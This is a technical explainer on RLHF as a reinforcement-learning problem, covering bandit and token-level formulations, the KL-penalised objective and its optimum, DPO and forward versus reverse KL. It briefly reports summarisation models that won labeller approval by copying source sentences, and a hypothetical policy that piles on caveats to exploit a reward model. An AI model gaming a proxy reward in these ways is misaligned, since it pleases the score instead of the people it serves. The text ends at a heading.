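# RLHF as a reinforcement-learning problem: bandits, KL-regularised objectives and assumptions about the reward

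## The RLHF pipeline in reinforcement-learning terms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Training on web text makes the network good at continuing documents, but answering people well is a different skill, and nobody knows how to write a formula for most of what people want from an answer. RLHF therefore fits a second network to people's choices between answers and uses its scores as the reward in a reinforcement-learning problem.

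Papers on RLHF usually describe this problem as a contextual bandit, in which the model receives a prompt, gives one response and gets one score, and the episode ends. Other papers describe the same training run as a long sequence of decisions, one for each token. The two descriptions are interchangeable for some purposes. When they are not, the reason is usually an assumption about the reward, or about who writes the text, that is easy to miss in the notation.

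### Three stages and one prompt

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), borrows an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person giving feedback preferred GPT-4's answer.

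A laboratory training its own model on this prompt would go through three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, gives a size for each.

The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good answers to prompts by hand, and training raises the probability the model assigns to those answers. OpenAI started from GPT-3, hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. The resulting model answers questions in roughly the right manner, and a frozen copy of it later serves as the reference policy π_ref.

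The next stage trains the reward model. The fine-tuned model generates several answers to the South Africa question, and a labeller ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. They replaced the fine-tuned network's last layer so that it output a single score r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y, then trained it until the preferred answer in a pair tended to score higher. The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. Training uses only these differences, so the zero point is arbitrary; OpenAI shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.

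In the optimisation stage, the model receives the South Africa prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it without any person reading it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes answers of that kind more or less probable. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that raises the log-probability of sampled actions in proportion to how well they scored and limits how much each update can change the model.

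The reward model is useful because it takes little compute to run, so it can score far more samples than human labellers could. On two writing-style tasks in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) got good results with 5,000 human comparisons, using the reward model to train the policy on two million sampled continuations.

### Policies, trajectories and returns

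The general framework for such a problem in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward for each state and action, and a probability distribution over the first state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives each action a probability in each state.

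Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, starts with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The state is the temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the transition is whatever the room's physics does next. A run of this system, state and action after state and action, is a trajectory τ. Its probability is a product:

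p(τ) = ρ(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ ∣ sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ ∣ sₜ, aₜ)

Here ρ(s₀) is the chance of the starting state, the π factors are the agent's choices, and the remaining factors are the world's replies. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones possibly counting for less:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount γ is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now, and at γ = 1 timing makes no difference. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

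A contextual bandit is a reinforcement-learning problem with only one step. The learner sees a context, takes one action and receives one reward, and the next context does not depend on that action. According to a footnote in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017), the name comes from "one-armed bandit" slot machines, where a gambler learns what the lever he pulled has paid and nothing about the others. In *One Framework to Rule Them All*, Cai (2025) writes that a reinforcement-learning problem becomes a contextual bandit if actions have no effect on the next state. The thermostat fails this condition because heating now changes the temperature a minute later. The South Africa question meets it, as long as the whole answer counts as the action, because the model's reply does not affect which prompt comes next in the dataset.

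### Two readings of the same model

The proviso about the whole answer matters, because one can also slice the answer into tokens. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, work out the token-level version element by element. With their mapping in the right-hand column, the two readings look like this:

| | Response-level reading (contextual bandit) | Token-level reading (MDP) |
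|---|---|---|
| State | the prompt x | the prompt plus the tokens written so far |
| Action | the whole response y | the next token |
| Policy | π(y ∣ x) | π(yₜ ∣ x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) |
| Transition | none; the next prompt comes from the dataset regardless of the response | certain: the chosen token joins the text |
| Reward | r(x, y), once | 0 until the last token, then r(x, y) |
| Horizon | one step | as many steps as the response has tokens |
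| Discount γ | plays no part | normally 1 |

On the token-level reading, a model that has written "Cyril" is in a new state, consisting of the question and that word, and must choose the next token. Each choice fully determines the next state, because the model's token is simply appended to the text, whereas a thermostat's action doesn't fully determine the next temperature. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so any token-level policy is also a policy over whole responses, and vice versa.

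Papers label the token-level formulation differently, but the disagreement is mostly about terminology. Chaudhari and colleagues call it an MDP. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls it a partially observable MDP in which the agent sees a history of tokens. It then treats the full sequence as the action, with a discount of 1 and no further actions for that prompt, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), an early paper on tuning sequence models, calls the system non-Markovian. The next token depends on all the text before it, so the process is Markov if the state includes all of that text, but not if it includes only the latest token.

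The discount factor γ can change which answers the agent learns to give. With γ = 1, a score that arrives after the last token counts equally towards the return at every token, and the return equals r(x, y) on both readings. Suppose instead that γ = 0.99 and that two answers, one of 20 tokens and one of 200, each score 3. Counted from the first token, the short answer's return is about 2.48 and the long one's about 0.41. The agent would then strongly favour short answers, even though no labeller had expressed that preference. Lambert explains that γ = 1 is the usual choice because it makes the algorithm treat every token as part of one action.

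Each reading has a practical drawback. The token-level agent chooses from a vocabulary of perhaps 32,000 tokens (as in Meta's early Llama models), and must do so hundreds of times before it receives a reward. The response-level agent chooses only once, but from a set too large to list. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) puts the number of possible outputs at about 10⁹⁴ for a sentence of twenty tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. Textbook bandit methods that try every action a few times are useless here. The pretrained model makes the problem tractable by giving nearly all of those outputs a negligible probability before RL training starts.

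### The objective with its penalty

If the reward model were perfect, the laboratory could simply maximise the expected score. Hardly anyone does this. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(· ∣ x) ‖ π_ref(· ∣ x) ) ]

Both averages run over prompts from the dataset, and the reward term also averages over the responses that the current policy writes. That term pulls the policy towards responses with high scores. The other term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

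KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y ∣ x) · log( π(y ∣ x) / π_ref(y ∣ x) )

To estimate the KL divergence, one samples many responses from the current policy, divides each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms it is measured in nats, and β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat.

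Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty. The best known is that the reward model is trustworthy only near the text it was trained on. Suppose it has learned, from pairs like the South Africa one, that answers with caveats win. Without the penalty, the policy might bury the president's name under a page of caveats. Labellers never compared text like that, so its score would mean very little. The second reason is that the penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its responses varied.

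The remaining reason for the KL penalty is that it can be part of the task's definition. In the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only style, and they relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. It would therefore be a mistake to read those experiments as if the learned reward were the real goal and the KL term only a precaution.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at each token. The log-ratio for a response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, so the total is the same as if they had penalised the whole response at once. Their preferred objective also had a third term, which rewarded the model for predicting ordinary web text well, because RLHF alone had made it worse on some public benchmarks. They called the weight of this term γ, which is unrelated to the discount factor.

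### A toy problem

A small example of the objective has one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. The best response is therefore the one the reference policy is least likely to give.

Left alone, the reference policy earns 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 on average. A policy that always answers C earns 3, at a distance of log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats from the reference. A compromise that gives A, B and C probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 earns 1.8 and lies about 0.58 nats away. Which of the three is best depends on the price:

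| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL from π_ref | Objective at β = 0.1 | at β = 1 | at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Compromise (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 1.8 | 0.58 | 1.74 | 1.22 | −1.12 |
| Always C (0, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 2.30 | 2.77 | 0.70 | −8.51 |

When β is small, always answering C scores highest of the three policies. At β = 5 the unchanged reference policy scores highest, and at β = 1 the compromise does. The compromise is only a guess, but a short derivation gives the exact optimum for any β in closed form.

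The example also shows that the direction of the divergence matters. The divergence from "always C" to the reference is 2.30 nats, but the divergence from the reference to "always C" is infinite, because the reference sometimes answers A and "always C" never does. RLHF uses the first direction, so a policy can drop a response entirely and incur only a finite penalty, but the penalty for adopting a response grows without limit as the reference's probability for that response approaches zero.

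### How this differs from ordinary reinforcement learning

Lambert lists what changes when the textbook framework is applied to a language model. The largest change is to the reward. A game or robot simulator has a built-in reward that the agent's designer has to accept. In RLHF, the designer trains the reward, can retrain it, and can get it wrong. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that a laboratory can check that its policy has improved on the estimated reward, but if the estimate is bad for the responses in question, this check may not show whether the policy has improved on the reward the laboratory cares about.

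RLHF also starts with a fine-tuned language model that already writes fluent and mostly sensible answers, and careless optimisation can ruin that ability. The reference policy is there to guard against this. A textbook agent that learns to control a thermostat or play a video game doesn't need one, because it starts by acting at random and has no skill to lose.

Lambert and Calandra point out that RLHF has no environment in the usual sense, only a stock of prompts and a reward model, so the agent's answer does not change the next prompt. In a real conversation it does, because the user reads the answer and replies to it. The bandit formulation can handle a conversation by treating everything said so far as the prompt, but it then gives an answer no credit or blame for its effect on what the user says next. Lambert notes that one can model several turns as a longer-horizon problem, although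 the standard set-up does not.

A single score covers the entire response. If GPT-4's answer wins its comparison, we can't tell from the label whether it won because it gave the right name or because it included a polite caveat. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that responses are scored whole because people can seldom say much about half a sentence. They add that learning is slower when feedback arrives only at the end.

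### Where the formulation came from

The bandit description came from machine translation and predates RLHF for language models. The historical systems described below are small or long retired, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, wanted a translation system that could learn from a user who can rate its translations but will not supply correct ones. "Structured prediction" means the output is a composite object, such as a sentence. "Bandit" means the learner finds out only the quality of the output it tried. They simulated the user with BLEU, an automatic score for overlap with a reference translation, and hid the reference from the learner.

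A year later, *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* extended the idea to neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* was motivated by the star ratings that Facebook users could give translated posts. It also states the difficulty clearly: the system is told how good its translation is, but not where the mistakes are or what a correct translation would look like.

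Cai sees no marked algorithmic difference between that work and RLHF. This seems right as a description of the training loop, which in both cases draws an input, samples an output, receives a score and updates the policy. But the slot-machine analogy fits RLHF less well, because a reward model can score as many responses to the same prompt as the laboratory chooses to sample, whereas a Facebook user rates one translation and moves on. Several of the algorithms in Cai's survey depend on this, because they compare each response with others to the same prompt. Human comparisons are the scarce resource in RLHF, and policy training does not use them directly.

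The comparisons came from work on problems that were sequential. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. They showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. Their reward model assigned a number to each step based on what the agent saw and did, and the probability of preferring a clip depended on the sum of those numbers over each clip. They left out discounting, and noted that this could be taken to mean that people do not care when in a clip something happens. The agent then maximised the predicted reward over entire games.

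Language-model work kept the comparisons and the method of fitting a reward to them, but it compared whole responses instead of clips and replaced the sum of per-step rewards with one number, r(x, y). This assumes less about the reward, because a sum of per-step rewards is only one form that number can take. It also loses information, because per-step rewards would show which part of the response earned the reward.

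The KL penalty also comes from KL control, the study of agents that maximise reward while staying near a prior policy. Jaques and colleagues applied this idea to sequence models. They trained a recurrent network on melodies, froze a copy as the prior policy, and then tuned the network with rewards that encoded rules of music theory. They did not trust the reward alone, because rules of harmony do not capture what makes a tune pleasant, and earlier methods let reinforcement learning overwrite what the network had learned from real music. They maximised E[r]/c − KL, which ranks policies exactly as E[r] − c·KL does, so their c is today's β. They wrote the objective both for whole sequences and token by token, with the sequence so far as the state.

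Ziegler and colleagues put the pieces together in 2019, on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, a reward model learned from their choices, and PPO maximised the score minus β times the log-ratio to the original model, with γ = 1. One practical trouble was that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. So in some experiments they fixed the distance and let β float:

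eₜ = clip( (KLₜ − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ · (1 + 0.1 · eₜ)

Clipping limits the relative error to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 10 nats, as it was for a task about cheerful text, and the policy has drifted to 15, the relative error is 0.5, which is clipped to 0.2, and β goes up by 2%. If the policy is at 9 nats, β goes down by 1%. At the maximum rate of increase, β takes about 35 updates to double. The summarisation experiments used a constant β instead, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. A constant β fixes the penalty on distance, and training determines how far the policy moves, whereas the controller adjusts β to keep the policy near a chosen distance. We can therefore infer little from β alone about how far a model has moved.

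The same paper reports an early problem with human labelling. The summarisation models trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers still preferred their summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts and 84% to 16% on news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers in a hurry had checked for copying, because copying is quick to spot and copied text is usually accurate. They acknowledged a mismatch between the quality they had wanted the model to learn and what the labellers had judged.

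In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper made the bandit description standard for language models. It described its setting as "a bandit environment which presents a random customer prompt and expects a response". Within that one-step environment, however, it applied a KL penalty at every token and used a value function, a network that estimates the return still to come. The paper therefore combined the one-step and token-level readings, apparently without any trouble. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

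The survey by Liu and colleagues still presents the same pipeline, bandit simplification and objective, although leading recipes from 2025 and 2026 have many more stages and other sources of reward.

### What the formulation takes for granted

A contextual bandit with a learned reward is a sensible model of this training only if several things hold, at least roughly.

1. A scalar reward exists. Chaudhari and colleagues call it the "oracular" reward: a function that gives each prompt and response one number, and that governs the feedback people give.
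2. Comparisons reveal it. People's choices between responses follow from the difference in reward by a known rule, so that enough choices would recover the reward up to its arbitrary zero point. The copied summaries are a reason for doubt.
3. It is fixed. The same response to the same prompt deserves the same number whoever the labeller is and whenever the question comes up. With many labellers this amounts to averaging their preferences, and the average may match no single person's.
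4. It belongs to the whole response. The score arrives once, at the end, and nothing is lost by withholding it until then.
5. Nothing outside the model changes the text midway. Each token joins the text exactly as the model chose it, with no search result, program output or interrupting user in between.

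## Deriving the optimal policy under a KL penalty

The compromise policy in the toy problem was a guess, but a formula gives the best policy exactly. For any β above zero and any reward with an upper limit, the KL-regularised objective is highest at

π*(y ∣ x) = π_ref(y ∣ x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y ∣ x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

The probability of a response under π* is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses, so the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert calls the result a reward-tilted reference in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the objective to work on optimal control from 2005 and 2007, which predates RLHF.

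### Finding the maximum

The objective is an average over prompts, and a policy without restrictions can set its probabilities for each prompt independently. It is therefore enough to solve the problem for one prompt and leave x out of the notation. The unknowns are the numbers π(y), one for each response, which must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets the derivation out line by line, with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint:

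L = Σ_y π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ_y π(y)·log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + λ · ( Σ_y π(y) − 1 )

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

r(y) − β · ( log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + c

where c collects everything that is the same for all responses. Taking exponentials and choosing c so that the probabilities add up to 1 produces the formula for π*. A zero derivative could in principle mark a minimum or a saddle, but the reward term is linear in the probabilities and the KL divergence is strictly convex, so the objective has a single peak and this is it.

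### The objective as a distance

There is a second proof that needs no calculus, and it gives more. Start from the divergence between an arbitrary policy π and π*, with all averages over responses that π writes, and substitute the formula for π*:

KL(π ‖ π*) = E[ log π(y) − log π*(y) ]

= E[ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β + log Z ]

= KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E[ r(y) ]/β + log Z

= log Z − J(π)/β

Rearranged, this is an exact identity, which Dymetman puts at the centre of his analysis:

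J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β · log Z does not depend on the policy, so raising the objective is the same as lowering the divergence to π*. The maximum value is β · log Z, which only π* reaches. The divergence here is the reverse KL, which puts the policy in training first and the target second. The forward KL is KL(π* ‖ π).

The identity holds for every policy, so it still applies when training is limited to the policies a particular network can express. The best of these is the one with the smallest reverse KL to π*, whether or not π* is among them.

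### The toy problem solved

The toy problem has reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3, so at β = 1 the three weights are 0.6, 0.3·e ≈ 0.815 and 0.1·e³ ≈ 2.009. They add up to Z ≈ 3.424, and dividing by Z gives the second row of this table:

| β | π* (A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL from π_ref | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.522, 0.319, 0.159 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
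| 1 | 0.175, 0.238, 0.587 | 2.00 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.014, 0.051, 0.935 | 2.86 | 1.95 | 1.88 |
| 0.1 | about 0, 0, 1 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 2.77 |

At β = 1 the compromise was a good guess, scoring 1.215 against the optimum's 1.231. The difference of 0.016 equals the KL divergence from the compromise to π*, as the identity implies. At β = 5 the unchanged reference policy scored 0.60, the highest of the three candidates, but a slightly tilted version of it scores higher.

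Z is usually impossible to compute for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. It drops out, however, when we compare two responses to the same prompt:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β )

Reward and β enter this ratio only as a quotient, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving β. For example, rewards of 0, 2 and 6 at β = 1 give the β = 0.5 row of the table. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards.

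Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. If A, B and C each gain 5 points, every weight and Z grow by a factor of e⁵, so the probabilities stay the same. This is why OpenAI could shift its reward model's scores to an average of zero without affecting which policy was best.

A response that the reference policy never gives stays at zero. Suppose a fourth response D had a reward of 1,000 and π_ref(D) = 0. Its weight would be 0 · exp(1000/β), which is 0 for every β. Real language models give every token some probability, so the practical question is how much extra reward a rare response needs. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, answer it by setting the ratio to 1. Two responses are equally likely under π* when

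r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β · ( log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂) )

If D had a reference probability of one in a billion, it would need about 18.4·β more reward than C to be equally likely. In the toy problem as it stands, C overtakes A as the most probable response when β falls below about 1.67.

### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule updates a belief by multiplying a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and then renormalising. The formula for π* has the same form. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior. On this reading, RLHF looks more like updating a model of text to reflect what people prefer than like training an agent to win a game.

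Their proof introduces a yes-or-no variable that means, roughly, "this response is good", and sets its probability to exp(r). A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must never be positive. If rewards have a maximum, one can subtract it to meet this condition without changing π*. In the toy problem the rewards become −3, −2 and 0, and at β = 1 these probabilities are about 0.05, 0.14 and 1. One could then sample from π* without any training by drawing a response from the reference policy, keeping it with that probability, and otherwise drawing again. About 17% of draws would be kept, and 59% of those would be C. Korbak and colleagues point out that, on this view, filtering a model's outputs and fine-tuning it with a KL penalty are two ways of approximating the same posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the equivalence for whole trajectories and uses it to simulate reinforcement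 learning for agents that are available only as black boxes.

Korbak and colleagues worried mainly about what happens without the penalty. With β = 0 the objective is the expected reward alone, and any probability on a response other than the best one lowers it, so the optimal policy in the toy problem always chooses C. They stress that neither better exploration nor a better reward would help, because even if r captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal policy would still produce only the top-scoring response. They concede that for translation or summarisation one may want just the best output, but reply that a full distribution also measures the model's uncertainty and that a model's single most likely output is frequently poor.

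They also argued that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They wrote that maximising reward without the KL penalty produces degenerate text, and that some methods outside reinforcement learning work well by minimising a divergence to a target distribution. The first claim has held up poorly. Lambert notes that many recent recipes for reasoning models and agents have no KL penalty to a reference model, though most of them use verifiable rewards, which are harder to exploit than learned ones.

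The Bayesian reading explains the form of the penalty but not what β should be. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, setting β = 0.1 means counting the same evidence ten times, and the value of 0.03 that Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit summaries means counting it about 33 times. The Bradley–Terry model gives the reward a natural unit, because exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) is the odds that a labeller picks y₁ over y₂. But it is not obvious that a model should give the two answers with those same odds. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on choosing such settings.

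The choice of prior is just as open. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the penalty as a way of conditioning a pretrained model, where a strong penalty gives a modest update and a very weak one treats the reward as certain truth. A commenter on the forum version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* thought that staying close to existing data was principled if the model is a good predictor, because the feedback then selects a conditional distribution from it. This is a reasonable defence of using a pretrained model as the prior, but a weaker one of using the usual reference policy, whose probabilities also reflect which contractors and prompts the laboratory chose for supervised fine-tuning.

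Korbak and colleagues also note that expected reward tends to rise in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, which their account did not explain. The formula for π* partly explains this. If the rewards of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy at a given β has an expected reward σ²/β higher than the reference policy's and a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) from it, so the gain is σ·√(2·KL). This relationship holds across the optimal policies for different values of β, but a single training run need not pass through them.

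### Direct preference optimisation

If each reward determines an optimal policy, one can also work backwards from a policy to the reward for which it is optimal. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to remove the separate reward model from RLHF. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y ∣ x)/π_ref(y ∣ x) ) + β · log Z(x)

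The awkward term is β · log Z(x), but it is the same for every response to a prompt. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on reward differences, so it cancels:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β · log( π*(y₁ ∣ x)/π_ref(y₁ ∣ x) ) − β · log( π*(y₂ ∣ x)/π_ref(y₂ ∣ x) ) )

Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and no longer a standard deviation. In the toy problem with β = 1, the log-ratios for A, B and C are −1.23, −0.23 and 1.77, which are the original rewards minus log Z ≈ 1.23. Subtracting B's log-ratio from C's cancels log Z and leaves the original reward gap of 2, so a labeller would prefer C to B with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

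Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces π* with the network in training, π_θ, and adjusts its weights until these probabilities fit the human choices. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β · log( π_θ(y_w ∣ x)/π_ref(y_w ∣ x) ) − β · log( π_θ(y_l ∣ x)/π_ref(y_l ∣ x) ) ) ]

This is the ordinary loss for training a reward model, with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward. Training needs no sampling from the policy. At the start, π_θ equals π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a predicted preference probability of one half. Each step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. When the implicit rewards differ by 2, a correctly ranked pair gets a weight of 0.12 and a wrongly ranked pair gets 0.88.

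Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution does not limit which choices or optimal policies can be represented. Rewards that differ only by a per-prompt constant predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy, and each family of such rewards contains a member of the form β · log(π/π_ref). In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat it on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

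DPO inherits the bandit formulation and its assumptions. The derivation assumes that people choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model. It fails if they always choose the same response, because no finite reward gap fits their choices and the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy. The loss also constrains only the gap between the two responses' log-ratios, so it can improve while the probabilities of both responses fall.

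### The same optimum, token by token

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, carried the result over to the token-level MDP. They use a value function V(s), the return to expect from state s, and a Q-function Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a there. With a KL penalty the optimal versions are

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · log π_ref(a ∣ s) + V*(s′)

V*(s) = β · log Σ_a exp( Q*(s, a)/β )

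π*(a ∣ s) = exp( (Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β )

where s′ is the state after appending token a, and V* is zero once the response has ended. Without the penalty, V* would be the largest Q-value. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed maximum, which is why such functions are called soft. Combining the three lines gives the log-ratio for a single token:

β · log( π*(a ∣ s)/π_ref(a ∣ s) ) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

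Writing the toy responses as tokens illustrates this. A is the single token u. B and C both begin with the token v, after which the reference policy completes B with probability 0.75 and C with probability 0.25. At β = 1 the soft value after v is log(0.75·e + 0.25·e³) ≈ 1.95, well above the average reward of 1.5 because the smoothed maximum gives extra weight to C's higher reward. The soft value at the prompt is log(0.6·1 + 0.4·e^1.95) ≈ 1.23, which equals log Z. The optimal policy chooses v with probability 0.825 and then C with probability 0.711, so it produces C with probability 0.587, as before.

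The token v has a log-ratio of 1.95 − 1.23 = 0.72 although it earns no reward. Its probability rises because C can still be reached after it. When the log-ratios are summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel in pairs, leaving the total reward minus V*(prompt). V*(prompt) equals β · log Z(x), so it also cancels when comparing responses to the same prompt.

On this basis, Rafailov and colleagues argue that a model trained with DPO has learned something about individual tokens from labels on whole responses. They found that a simple search for high-likelihood text improved such a model's answers. However, a token's log-ratio combines the reward for that token with the change in what remains attainable, so it doesn't measure how much a labeller liked the token.

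*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the log-ratio to agents that call tools and talk to users. The method runs two public checkpoints, such as Qwen3.5-9B and its base model, over an agent's trajectory and scores each step by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the base model. Because tool outputs and user messages are unpredictable, the intermediate values no longer cancel, and the sum of log-ratios does not recover the total reward. The log-ratio for one action still equals its advantage at the optimum, since it compares actions in the same state. The paper uses these scores to pick the best of eight trajectories, to predict failures and to find the step where a group of agents went wrong. Across five benchmarks and four model families, the scores beat measures of the model's confidence as well as reward models trained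 for such work.

The theory supports the method less firmly than its results might suggest. The equality holds for the exact optimum, but the released checkpoints are not exact optima, and they are not always the policy and reference from a single training run. The log-ratio also uses the soft value as its baseline, so its average under the optimal policy is a KL divergence, which is positive whenever the policy has moved from the reference. An advantage over the average action would instead have a mean of zero. The team also chose the way of combining token scores that worked best on each task, which may bias the comparison in the method's favour.

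### Forward and reverse KL

Textbooks usually describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering. Reverse KL averages over the policy's samples, so missing one of the target's peaks (its modes) increases it by only a limited amount. Forward KL averages over samples from the target, so it becomes very large if the policy leaves out something the target often produces. Lambert points out that supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL to its training data, whereas reinforcement learning with the KL penalty minimises a reverse KL to π*.

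*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in reasoning models to reverse KL. It proposes approximating the forward KL within groups of sampled responses, because the full version would require samples from the target. GX-Chen and colleagues think the usual intuition about the two divergences is misleading here. When a bell curve is fitted to a target with two peaks, the direction of the divergence determines whether the curve settles on one peak or straddles both. But a flexible model can reproduce both peaks, and both divergences are zero when it matches the target. They therefore think the shape of the target matters, rather than the direction of the divergence.

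Changing the direction of the penalty does change the target. With β · KL(π_ref ‖ π) subtracted from the expected reward, the optimum becomes

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives both optima side by side. In the toy problem at β = 1, the forward penalty gives A, B and C about 0.19, 0.14 and 0.67. The top response thus gets more than the 0.59 it has under the reverse penalty, which is hard to square with the idea that forward KL spreads probability around.

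At small β the comparison reverses. With β = 0.1, the forward penalty still leaves A and B a combined probability of about 3.5%, while the reverse penalty leaves them less than a millionth of a per cent. C reaches 99% when β falls to about 0.34 under the reverse penalty and to about 0.03 under the forward one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, under the forward penalty, the probability left for everything except the best strategy is at most β · (1 − p)/Δ, where p is the reference probability of the best strategy and Δ is its lead in reward over the runner-up. That probability therefore still goes to zero as β does. For the toy problem at β = 0.1, the bound is 4.5%.

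Spreading probability more widely does not always help. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL penalties on mathematical reasoning with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and got better results from reverse KL. The paper's explanation is that the forward penalty kept the model's choices too random for mathematical reasoning.

### Whether the optimum itself loses diversity

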